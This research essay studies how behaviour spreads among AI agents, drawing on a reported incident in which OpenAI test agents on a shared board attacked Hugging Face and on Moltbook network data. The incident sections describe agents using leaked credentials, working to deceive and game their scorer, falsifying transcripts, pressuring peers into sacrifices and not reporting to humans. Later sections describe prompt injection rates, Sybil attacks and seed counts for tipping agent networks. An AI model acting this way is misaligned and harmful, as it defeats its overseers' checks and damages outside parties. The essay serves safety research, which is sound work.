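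The number of agents posting on the board grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour. At that rate, it would have reached about 2,800 after six hours, instead of 76. A contagion with tens of thousands of agents still to reach would not normally slow down so soon, but it would if only a small group of agents was searching the service at the time. Many more joined on July 10 and 11, after OpenAI had launched new batches of agents. The board's growth therefore mostly reflects how many agents went looking for help, and is weak evidence of how many new members each existing one brought in.

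Another board had started five hours before this one but attracted far fewer agents. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) mentions two more boards on the same service and at least two meeting places on the open internet. A board is more useful to an agent if many others already use it, which is one of the reasons Centola and Macy give for complex contagion. But the successful board may just have been easier to use.

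### The jump on July 11

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive it. Some hoped to find clues about the scorer in data stored at Hugging Face.

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. A second agent reproduced this and posted the result. A third then posted an alert and created a place on the board to organize the work.

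Participation in the attack had been about 20%, but it began to climb rapidly at around 06:00 UTC, less than two hours after the breakthrough, and eventually exceeded 90%. More agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00 than in any other hour. These percentages refer to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and they include agents that may have helped only briefly.

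About 700 of the board's 1,200 members joined the attack. Some of the other 500 had stopped running before it began, so they shouldn't all be counted as refusing. The 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched.

We can't tell how long the agents would have kept taking part in the attack, because a large share of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

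### The reasons agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour and label why each one joined. Most had several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
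| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The main reason was to understand the scorer for about 60 of the 100, to find solutions or records for about 30, and something else, such as an assignment or helping peers, for about ten.

The table has no label for "others are already doing it", so it can't show how common this reason was. But one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others may have been swayed by a busy board without saying so, just as the influence of a cheating peer didn't show in the team chat in Ozer and colleagues' experiment.

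The counts are also less certain than they look. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and wrote over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check in six days. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check the reasons in the table carefully. If the analysis was too charitable, some decisions it presented as reasoned may have been impulsive or imitative.

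### Recruiters and a veto

Although every agent could read the whole board, some had far more influence than others. One agent took charge of much of the work on the scorer and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, directly or through others. Centola and Macy allowed for hubs that can single-handedly get their contacts to adopt a behavior, and this agent may have been one.

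It told some agents to act as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up the work budgets OpenAI gave them, and asked those agents to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others, and added "please honor commit". The reluctant agent reasoned that its gut was against wasting its remaining budget, but fairness required it to go ahead. It apparently decided to, though the investigators could not confirm that it did. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated until others told it to sacrifice itself, then agreed that this was rational. Cotra writes that agents pressed one another into these sacrifices "in a very human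 way".

These cases show that peers can persuade an agent to act against its own assigned task, and that appeals to promises and fairness can be part of the persuasion. It is unclear how many peers this takes, since we don't know whether the agent with the large budget would have given in to the first request. Most of the pressure came during the experiments on the scorer. Joining the attack on Hugging Face put an agent's own task at less risk, and most of the 100 joiners joined without an assignment.

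Peers could also hold an agent back. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents on the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent dropped the idea after this single objection, even though both were working with a group engaged in hacking. It probably helped that vetoes were an established custom on the board, but agents did not always respect them. Another agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

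### Refusals that stayed private

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One agent continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that saw signs of the attack, concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take any part in it. There may have been others, since *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that some agents refused and quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

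No agent reported the attack to a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered reporting hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity, but none did. Some decided that it wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

The refusal that Wijk and colleagues describe comes from the agent's private reasoning, and they don't mention the agent telling the others. If refusals mostly stayed private, agents reading the board saw hundreds of participants and hardly any opponents. That may have mattered, since Ozer and colleagues' DeepSeek agents cheated much less often when a peer openly reported the problem than when it said nothing.

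### One contact or hundreds?

Agents that discovered the board during the attack joined very quickly. A new arrival could see messages from hundreds of participants on its first visit, which would have met a threshold of one, ten or 100 peers at once. We therefore can't infer the agents' threshold from how quickly they joined. Their speed looks like evidence of simple contagion if we count the board as one contact, but each visit exposed them to many peers.

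The 533 longer-standing members are more informative. Before the breakthrough, 107 of them (about 20%) were already working on Hugging Face, while more than 400 were not. If seeing a handful of peers take part had been enough to make an agent join, most of the 400 should have joined by then. This is evidence against both a low threshold and a simple contagion that passes easily between agents. It isn't conclusive, because the board carried thousands of messages and some agents may not have noticed what the 107 were doing.

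Two explanations remain for the jump. Agents may have needed to see more than a fifth of the group take part before joining, or they may have responded to the news that someone had found a method that worked. The timing favours the news explanation, since participation rose sharply soon after the second agent reproduced the breakthrough. But the peak came about three hours later, when agents could also see that many others had switched. The first agents to join may therefore have responded to the news, and later ones to the number already taking part.

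Experiments can separate the effect of how many peers use a method from the effect of learning whether it works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 such experiments, with 20,111 agents from six models. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task in a way that its designers did not intend. A single accepted cheat spread through teams of coding agents that seldom cheated on their own, and cheating also passed from neighbour to neighbour in networks of 256 agents. But agents working alone, with no peers to imitate, also cheated after reading one sentence that explained how work was accepted, so information was enough to cause cheating.

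The same may be true of many agents in July, although the reproduced breakthrough proved only that they could get into Hugging Face's data. It had not led the scorer to accept anything.

### Agents that were already looking for a way to cheat

The agents on the board were not a random sample of those that OpenAI launched. Only 22% of all the tasks had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

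*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident, in which agents decide whether to use a shared board. Half of the agents could not finish their task because, according to a note, the key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake. Some of them began coordinating on the board, although only a single line in a configuration file mentioned it. None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, which suggests that an agent that can do its job may never see what its peers are urging.

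The agents that did look were probably willing to cheat before they encountered other agents. In another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), nearly all agents attempted to cheat. In May, during training, an agent that could not find a file it needed used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for it. In its account, OpenAI does not attribute this to another agent's influence.

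This selection helps explain how participation could exceed 90%. It also makes the incident a weaker example of subversion, because most of these agents were already looking for ways around their instructions when they found the board. Their peers could still change how far they went, from cheating on a test to attacking another company. OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from agents that led others to deviate from their goal.

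### Similar models, a common aim and training to collaborate

About 95% of the participants were copies of one model. Copies that receive the same news will often make the same decision without influencing one another, just as people in a street open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Participation could also jump suddenly if similar agents did respond to how many others had joined. In Granovetter's crowd, people's thresholds were spread out, so each new rioter brought in only a few others. If hundreds of agents have almost the same threshold and watch the same board, they will all join at nearly the same time once that threshold is reached.

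Almost all of the agents also aimed to deceive the same scorer, so a discovery by one could help the rest. An agent might therefore have joined because the attack seemed the most promising project on the board, regardless of how many others had joined. The investigators saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others, as self-interest alone would have favoured. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks and often took up whatever job was open.

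Training may explain some of this willingness. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Its models normally collaborate through an official tool, but during training some had learned to use improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and training then reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

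Agents had been using a message board since May. OpenAI erased it on July 6 when it rebuilt the shared service, and resumed its tests the next day. By July 8, agents had created a new board. No messages had survived for the new agents to learn from, so either they reinvented the idea or the model had acquired the habit in training. A habit acquired in training reaches every copy of a model at once, and a map of which agents messaged each other would not show how it spread.

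*OpenAI-HuggingFace* offers some support for the idea that training played a role. When its researchers told agents that they had been trained to collaborate with others when helpful, the agents contacted others much more often. The researchers call this crude evidence, since a sentence in a prompt is not the same as training. Agents trained this way may also treat a peer's request as a legitimate instruction. An assignment from one agent could then be enough to make another join, which might explain some of the 25 joiners who mentioned an assignment.

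### A technique that reached only 7%

Agents also used the board to share a technique for falsifying parts of their own transcripts, hoping to deceive the scorer. The technique's developers posted ready-made code, and at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. But the investigators found evidence of the technique's use in only 96 transcripts, or about 7%, all in small tests. They probably missed some cases.

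This is most fairly compared with the 58% of all board members that joined the attack, since the 90% figure covers only the longer-standing ones. The difference is still large, and the same board displayed both, so agents clearly didn't copy everything they saw there.

Trying the technique was riskier for an agent than joining the attack. Early mistakes crashed some agents or left them unable to use their tools, and many doubted that the technique would fool the scorer. Agents also had less reason to all try it, because the whole group could learn from a few successful tests that it worked, while the attack involved many separate jobs. Ease of use may also have mattered. At least three agents seem to have found similar techniques earlier, but the two whose runs continued apparently posted no convenient code, and their versions did not spread.

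Agents weighed risks in other cases too. The agent that first proposed one of the dangerous experiments on the scorer later cancelled its own experiment because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Risk seems to have influenced which agents took part, as it did among the volunteers for Freedom Summer, who faced a far graver choice. A model with a single threshold for joining would miss this effect, because the same agents on the same board accepted one project and mostly left another alone.

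### Data that would decide

Some of the necessary records already exist in a partial database of about 110,000 messages from the board. The investigators' AI tools matched many of these messages with the agents that wrote and read them in order to classify the messages. A researcher could use these records to estimate how many different participants each agent had read about before it joined, and whether it had seen the reproduced breakthrough. If agents that had read about the attack from one peer joined as readily as those that had read about it from 20, one contact was probably enough for an agent to join.

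The same comparison should include the agents that stayed out, at most about 50 of the 533. If they read the same messages as the joiners, exposure alone can't explain who joined. But the agents chose what to read, and those that read more about the attack may already have been more interested in it.

An experiment could avoid this problem by recreating the board in a sealed environment and controlling what each new agent sees there.

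| What a new agent sees | If a working method is what matters | If the number of peers is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| One peer posts a working method | Most join | Few join |
| 100 peers say they have joined, but nobody has a method | Few join | Most join |
| 100 peers have joined and post a working method | Most join | Most join |

Agents that arrived at the height of the real attack saw conditions like those in the last row, where both explanations predict the same result. To test for selection, the experimenter could give half the agents tasks they can solve and show every agent the board. Other versions of the experiment could mix different models or add a peer that openly refuses.

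The research model that drove the attack may not be available for such a test. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. Researchers could test how other models respond to a board, but those models may not have learned the same habits in training.

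## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, on January 28, 2026. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topical communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote. Officially, humans can only watch. The agents belong to thousands of different people and have no common task, unlike the agents in the July incident, which shared one aim.

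Moltbook had more than 2.6 million registered agents by February 12, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), but far fewer take part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) counts about 185,000 active agents, over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Meta bought the platform in March, and it was still running in December.

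### How agents read and post

The agents run on OpenClaw, the program that Zhang and colleagues attacked with self-copying messages. Owners describe an agent's personality and habits in text files. An agent can also have a memory file, but *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the file usually doesn't include everything the agent has read.

OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. The agent browses Moltbook, decides whether to post or comment, then goes dormant again. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 86% of first contacts between agents began when one of them discovered a new post, rather than through mentions, direct messages or trending posts.

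This routine could weaken reinforcement. When an agent reads one peer's endorsement in the morning and another's in the afternoon, the second can add to the first only if the agent kept a note of the first or sees both posts again.

### How far people steer the agents

Soon after the launch, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open. The records showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent. In February, Moltbook added a test to keep humans out, but an owner can still tell an agent what to write.

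Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how common human influence was. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will make the intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, and took a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were below 0.5, 55% were above 1, and the other 30% were unclear.

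The true share of autonomous agents may be higher. If an agent wakes regularly but posts with probability p each time, its score is √(1 − p), so it must post on more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. Moltbook also shut down for 44 hours during the two weeks Li studied. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours would score about 1.1 and seem to have a human behind it.

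The shutdown also provided some support for the measure. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 88% of the authors that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. We would expect this if agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners.

Li also traced six themes that drew wide attention, including claims of consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism. None clearly began with an autonomous agent. At one stage, four accounts that acted within a second of one another wrote 32% of all comments. Apparent agreement among many agents on Moltbook may therefore come from one person with several accounts.

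### Many comments, few conversations

The two main early studies drew a tie from each commenting agent to the agent it responded to. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered Moltbook's first 12 days, and Li, Ma and colleagues covered roughly the first week.

| Measure | Price and colleagues | Li, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the network | 14,067 | 22,021 |
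| Average number of ties | 15 | 19 |
| Most ties of any agent | 3,473 outgoing; 423 incoming | 16,879 in total |
| Ties that run in both directions | 1% | 13% |

Agents varied widely around these averages. In Li, Ma and colleagues' network, half of the agents had five ties or fewer. Price and colleagues found that many accounts were active only briefly, with a median of 2.5 minutes between an account's first and last actions.

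Price and colleagues' figure for two-way ties is a lower bound, because they could collect only direct comments on posts, and at most 100 per post. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports 20%, still below the 30–70% it cites for some human networks. Moltbook's newness doesn't seem to explain the difference, because *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found less reciprocity on Moltbook in its first six months than on Reddit in the six months after it let users create communities.

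Reply threads are shallow too. Li, Ma and colleagues counted 496,921 comments on posts but only 19,580 replies to comments. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 91% of authors never returned to the threads they had started. An agent on Moltbook therefore seldom gets the chance to press another agent over several turns, the way the recruiters did in July.

Some hubs on Moltbook are agents that comment on thousands of posts, and others are agents that attract many comments. Price and colleagues' top-20 lists for the two roles had no names in common. An agent that comments must have received the post, so the author can influence the commenter. The commenter can influence the author only if the author comes back to read the comment. The agent with 3,473 outgoing ties may therefore have had little influence, while the most popular author drew comments from 423 agents, or 3% of the network.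 That author's real audience was probably larger, because these data don't record agents that read without commenting.

An attacker may need far fewer committed agents to overturn a convention if those agents are hubs, but they would have to remain hubs. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the most influential agents changed from day to day.

### Clustering without close-knit groups

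Average clustering in Li, Ma and colleagues' network was 54%. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports more clustering than in nearly all the human networks it used for comparison. High clustering might reflect close-knit groups, which favour complex contagion, but hubs can also produce it.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports average clustering of 47% per agent, meaning that on average 47% of the possible pairs among an agent's contacts have ties. The figure is only 4% when every pair of contacts in the network counts equally. Hubs can produce this gap. If an agent has five contacts and one is a hub with ties to the other four, then four of the ten possible pairs have ties, so the agent's clustering is 40% even if the other four contacts have no ties to one another. The hub's own contacts mostly have no ties to each other,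 but the average over agents counts the hub only once, however many pairs of contacts it has.

The results also depend on how a tie is defined. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days and constructs the network in three ways, gives 39–49% for the second measure. Price and colleagues also built a network in which two agents had a tie if they had posted in the same submolt. It had about 32 million ties among 10,191 agents, but most of these ties are weak evidence of who read whom.

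### Bridges between communities

At first sight, Moltbook has plenty of ties for the wide bridges that complex contagion needs. Price and colleagues divided their comment network into 56 communities and found that 70% of ties ran between them. These 75,529 ties average 49 for each of the 1,540 pairs of communities. A contagion that requires two adopting contacts needs a bridge of only three ties.

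But those three ties have to be in the right places. If 49 ties led to 49 different readers, each reader would have only one source. Many ties also run through the same few accounts. One agent commented in 250 submolts, while 63% of commenters stayed in only one. *MoltGraph* likewise found that a very small set of agents held the connecting positions, and *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found little redundancy between groups. Moltbook therefore has many ties between communities, but probably fewer wide bridges than the number of ties suggests.

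Agents may, however, encounter several adopters without bridges. In Li, Ma and colleagues' data, 70% of English posts were in one general submolt. An agent browsing it can see posts from many unconnected authors in one visit, as on a shared board. The order in which Moltbook displays posts could then matter more than ties between agents.

### Little change after reading a post

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents' writing changes after contact with others. For each post an agent commented on, the researchers compared the post with about 20 of the agent's own posts from before the comment and 20 from after it. They did the same for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. On average, agents' later writing moved no closer in meaning to the posts they had commented on than to the random ones.

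Votes had no visible effect on content either. The researchers divided each agent's posts into groups of about ten and checked whether each group resembled the most popular posts in the one before. The results looked the same when they shuffled the scores.

The comment test is strong evidence that what agents write about isn't easily influenced, because commenting on a post is good evidence that an agent read it. But the test measures the effect of one post at a time, so it can't rule out that several peers together could have an effect. It also covers only agents that post often, and their owners' instructions may keep them on one subject whatever they read. The test would also miss an agent that obeyed a single harmful instruction and then went on writing about the same subject as before.

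Communities can grow more distinct even if their members don't influence one another. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 submolts over 100 days, up to May 6. On average, the difference in vocabulary between two submolts grew by about a third. Posts became significantly more alike within 12 submolts, though less alike within eight. But long-standing members did not converge. Newcomers' first posts already resembled those of the submolt they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed longer.

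The study didn't measure what each agent had read. Owners may cause much of the sorting, since they write the descriptions that shape an agent's interests.

### Repeated phrases

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, tried to distinguish simple from complex contagion directly. They searched three weeks of posts by 90,704 agents for phrases of two to five words that more than one agent had used. They counted earlier uses of a phrase as exposures and a new agent's use of it as adoption. They concluded that each additional exposure had less effect on adoption than the one before, contrary to what complex contagion predicts.

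Their estimates don't support this conclusion. In their model, the log-odds of adoption after x exposures are

−4.88 + 0.328x − 0.0074x²

The negative last term makes the log-odds rise ever more slowly, but the probability can still accelerate. The table converts the formula into probabilities, taking x as a plain count, and compares them with the probabilities expected if each exposure acted independently and had the same effect as the first.

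| Exposures | Yee and Koh's model | Independent exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 22% | 6.2% |

The model's curve levels off only at about 22 exposures. Before that, it rises faster than it would if each exposure acted independently. Reinforcement would produce such a rise, but the rise isn't good evidence of reinforcement either, because some phrases are far more popular than others, and St-Onge and colleagues showed that such a mixture can make a simple contagion look complex.

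In a second analysis by Yee and Koh, the rate of adoption instead fell by 47% with each additional exposure. This may be because most agents that still haven't used a phrase after many exposures never will.

Neither analysis observed which posts each agent saw, so an agent that used a phrase may never have seen the earlier posts containing it. Two agents can also use the same two words by chance, or because one owner runs both. Only six of the 10,323 cascades concerned behaviour rather than wording or skills, which is too few to analyse.

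### Votes, instructions and the platform's own rules

There is some evidence that agents respond to one another in other ways. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed about 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents posted more after receiving upvotes and converged on the norms of their communities. Early hostility in a thread was followed by more conflict. The upvote result is compatible with Li, Li and Zhou's, because votes could change how much an agent posts without changing what it posts about. But votes were not assigned at random, and an owner who sees a post succeed may tell the agent to write more. Hostile replies can also follow one another because the subject is divisive. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that links between replies do not establish causation.

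Themes have also spread widely and then faded. Price and colleagues found religious language in 14% of posts on January 29 and in under 4% by February 8, while talk of cryptocurrency rose from under 4% to a peak of 16%. They counted keywords but did not measure exposure, and owners had an obvious reason to promote their own tokens.

Attempts to make other agents act are common. Li, Ma and colleagues cite a study by Manik that found language urging an action in 18.4% of posts. Ning Li cites another that found prompt injections, texts written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, in 2.6% of content. If the injections were spread evenly, an agent that read 40 items would have a 65% chance of meeting at least one. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity and two spam campaigns. A single exposure to such instructions can be enough, as the attacks on OpenClaw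 showed, but these counts don't measure how many agents obeyed.

The clearest changes in behaviour came from the platform. *Form Without Function* found that agents' behaviour shifted when Moltbook changed the instruction files it gives them or capped their activity, while softer guidance had little effect. A new instruction file can reach agents throughout the network without passing from one to another. Anyone who gained control of the file could try to subvert many agents at once, however they are connected.

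## Where the cases agree and differ, and what each network layout does

The table compares the cases by whether one contact was enough for adoption. The last column rates the evidence on that question only.

| What spread | Was one contact enough? | How researchers knew who was exposed | Network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration for a health forum | Sometimes, but a second invitation helped | They sent every invitation | Clustered or random, assigned | Good |
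| A voucher for mobile data | Rarely; two friends had six times the effect of one | They chose at random whom to encourage | Customers' phone contacts | Good |
| Far-right ideology in the United States | Unknown | They inferred it from dates and places | Unknown | Weak |
| Going to Mississippi in 1964 | Possibly, for some volunteers | Applicants had listed their friends | Friendships and campus groups | Weak |
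| Self-copying jailbreaks | Yes, if the input suited the model | They controlled or logged the messages | Mostly random pairs | Strong |
| Forecasts of weather and traffic | Only for credulous agents | They stated a number of peers in the prompt | Ring or random, 30 agents | Good, for two small models |
| Political posts | Sometimes, for agents with two or three contacts | They stated a number of peers in the prompt | Random, or with hubs | Good, for one model |
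| Cheating on coding tasks | For some agents, depending on the model | They logged who read the message | Teams of four | Good |
| A new word in the naming game | Usually not, but one partner could count repeatedly | They recorded every game | Well mixed, even or uneven | Good, within the game |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Unknown | They have partial records of what agents read | Shared board | Weak |
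| Topics and phrases on Moltbook | Unknown | They saw posts and comments, not reading | Public forum with hubs | Weak |

Both kinds of contagion occur among AI agents, and some people also adopt after one contact while others seem to need more. The human cases have no equivalent of a jailbreak, which works without persuading anyone. In all four cases with weak evidence, nobody assigned exposure at random. These include the cases closest to subversion outside the laboratory, where it matters most to know how many contacts adoption takes.

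### The message and the agent together

The cases suggest that whether a contagion is simple or complex depends on the combination of message and agent. If so, changing either one could change how many contacts it takes for an agent to adopt the message.

The earlier cases support this. Far more peers had to endorse an implausible forecast than a plausible one before Mistral accepted it, and changing only Qwen's instructions could make it accept a forecast after one endorsement or reject it after ten.

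Laustsen and colleagues varied both the sending and the receiving model. Each receiver classified texts, for example as sarcastic or literal, then answered again after reading one peer's opposing answer and explanation. An influence score from 0 to 1 measured how much more likely the receiver became to give the peer's answer. Most scores were above 0.5, so one peer was often enough to sway a model. Scores varied more with the receiving model than with the sending one, but the pairing also mattered. gpt-oss-20b was 17–79% less open to influence from other models than from a copy of itself, while Llama-70B was 13–27% more open to others. In 7–15% of exchanges, depending on the task, an opposing answer made the receiver more likely to repeat its own.

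Testing a model alone didn't reveal how easily a peer could sway it. Gemma-27B nearly always gave the same answer when asked a question ten times, yet it was the most easily swayed of the larger models on every task.

On the July board, too, some practices spread more easily than others. The main list of messages had grown so long that some agents created personal inboxes. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent inspected another's inbox within about seven minutes of its creation and copied the idea. The copying agent may have seen other inboxes, but one useful and harmless example could have been enough. Most agents on the board never used the technique for falsifying transcripts, which had crashed some of the agents that tried it.

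The pairing doesn't explain everything, because the same agent responded differently to the same post depending on how many accounts it followed. To predict what an agent will do, we therefore also need to know what it can see of its peers. The evidence is mixed on whether the number of contacts matters for people too. Baumann and Starnini cite a study in which Skype users' thresholds, measured as a share of their contacts, didn't seem to depend on how many contacts they had. They also cite Twitter research in which highly connected users were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention.

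### Four layouts for 100 agents

Suppose 100 agents all follow one of three strict rules, and adoption is permanent. An agent adopts once one contact has adopted, once two have, or once a quarter of its contacts have.

In the clustered ring, each agent has ties to the two nearest agents on each side. In the random network, each agent has ties to four randomly chosen agents. In the third layout, an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work to others) has ties to 99 workers, and the workers have ties only to it. On the shared board, every agent reads the posts of the other 99.

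The next table shows the outcome with two seeds. The seeds are neighbours in the ring and the random network, and workers in the orchestrator's team.

| Layout | One contact | Two contacts | A quarter of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered ring | All adopt in 25 rounds | All adopt in 49 rounds | All adopt in 25 rounds |
| Random network | All adopt in about 5 rounds | Usually nobody else adopts | All adopt in about 5 rounds |
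| Orchestrator and workers | All adopt in 2 rounds | Only the orchestrator adopts | Nobody else adopts |
| Shared board | All adopt in 1 round | All adopt in 1 round | Nobody else adopts |

In the ring and the random network, each agent has four contacts, so the one-contact and quarter rules give the same result. In the orchestrator network, the two-contact rule lets the two seeded workers convert the orchestrator, but the spread stops there because every other worker has only one contact. Under the quarter rule, the orchestrator doesn't adopt until 25 of its 99 workers have. The remaining workers then all adopt, because the orchestrator is their only contact.

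The smallest seed that leads everyone to adopt also varies greatly.

| Layout | One contact | Two contacts | A quarter of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered ring | 1 | 2, if close together | 1 |
| Random network | 1 | About 11, if placed at random | 1 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 1 | 99 (every worker) | 1 if it is the orchestrator, otherwise 25 |
| Shared board | 1 | 2 | 25 |

The figure of 11 comes from the tipping point of one-ninth calculated earlier for large networks, so it is only approximate for 100 agents.

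An attacker also has to know where to place the seeds. Two randomly placed seeds on the ring share a contact only about 8% of the time. The chance is about 12% in the random network, but the spread there usually stops after one or two more agents, whereas on the ring it reaches everyone.

*Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, cites *NetSafe*'s conclusion that denser networks are easier to attack. This holds for the one-contact and two-contact rules, where extra ties can only help a contagion spread. But under the quarter rule, the densest layout needs 25 seeds, while the two sparse networks need one each.

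Experiments with real teams don't rank the layouts consistently either. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, star teams completed harmful browser tasks in 31% of cases, chains in 16% and fully connected teams in 7%. On a benchmark for harmful code, chains had the highest rate, at 42.5%, compared with 20.6% for fully connected teams and 17.5% for stars. This was partly because chains rarely refused the harmful code tasks at the planning stage. The strict rules leave out this kind of refusal.

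### Where a real model falls

The thresholds that Baumann and Starnini measured in Mistral lie between a fixed number and a fixed share. For an orchestrator or a board member with 99 contacts, their figures for 50 and 152 contacts suggest a threshold of roughly 10 to 20, well above two but below 25. The estimate is rough because the responses of agents with about 100 contacts varied widely from post to post.

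In the smaller neighbourhoods, the same model could follow different rules for different posts. An agent with four contacts needed about two of them to share "Migration must be limited" before sharing it, so this post would spread on the ring roughly as the two-contact rule predicts. The gun-rights post would be closer to the one-contact rule. Agents were nearly certain to share any of the posts when all their contacts had, so a worker whose only contact is the orchestrator would almost always follow it. These predictions are inferred from how agents shared posts, and agents may need more support before they act against their principals.

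A board can also tip with fewer seeds than an agent's threshold suggests. If each new adopter prompts all the others to decide again, and 98 agents are undecided, a 1% chance that each will adopt is enough for one adopter to bring in about one more. Each new adopter also raises the count the others see, which can raise their chance of adopting. A high threshold therefore protects a large board only if agents almost never adopt when the count is below it.

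### One party posing as many peers

The calculation treats every contact as a separate agent. A human recruiter would struggle to pose as five of someone's friends, but one party can easily run five AI agents or give one agent five names. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker can also compromise other agents and make them speak on the attacker's behalf. Either method can exploit any process that treats the number of agents as a signal.

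The attacker may not need the extra accounts. In the Boston experiments, Banerjee and Moghaddas simply stated in the prompt that a number of peers had accepted the forecast. The peers did not exist, but the models still responded to the number. If an agent believes a message that reports ten endorsements, that one message can meet a threshold of ten. A contagion that is complex in theory could then spread through single contacts. False credentials could also help, since naming an authoritative source made Qwen more willing to accept even an impossible commuting time.

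On the board of 100, an attacker needs only two invented accounts under the two-contact rule but 33 under the quarter rule, because each new account also adds to the total. With 33 added, every agent would see 132 others, a quarter of them invented. Controlling that many accounts would not be unusual on Moltbook, where each human account controlled an average of 88 agents. Extra accounts don't always help, however. In one earlier experiment, four accounts were no more persuasive than one, though no reader could see that the four agreed.

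The agents in the July incident ran into this problem because anyone could post on their board under any name. One agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By July 13, at least 19 had posted public keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

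A signature can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that two keys belong to different agents, because one agent can create many keys. To count peers reliably, the agents would have needed someone outside the group to issue one key to each of them.

### Copies as witnesses

Even real, separate agents may not be independent sources. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors that models made when estimating quantities. In the main data set, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. If N answers have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

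N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth only 1.10. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so even 30 different models would be worth only about 1.7.

Using models from several companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between AI judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

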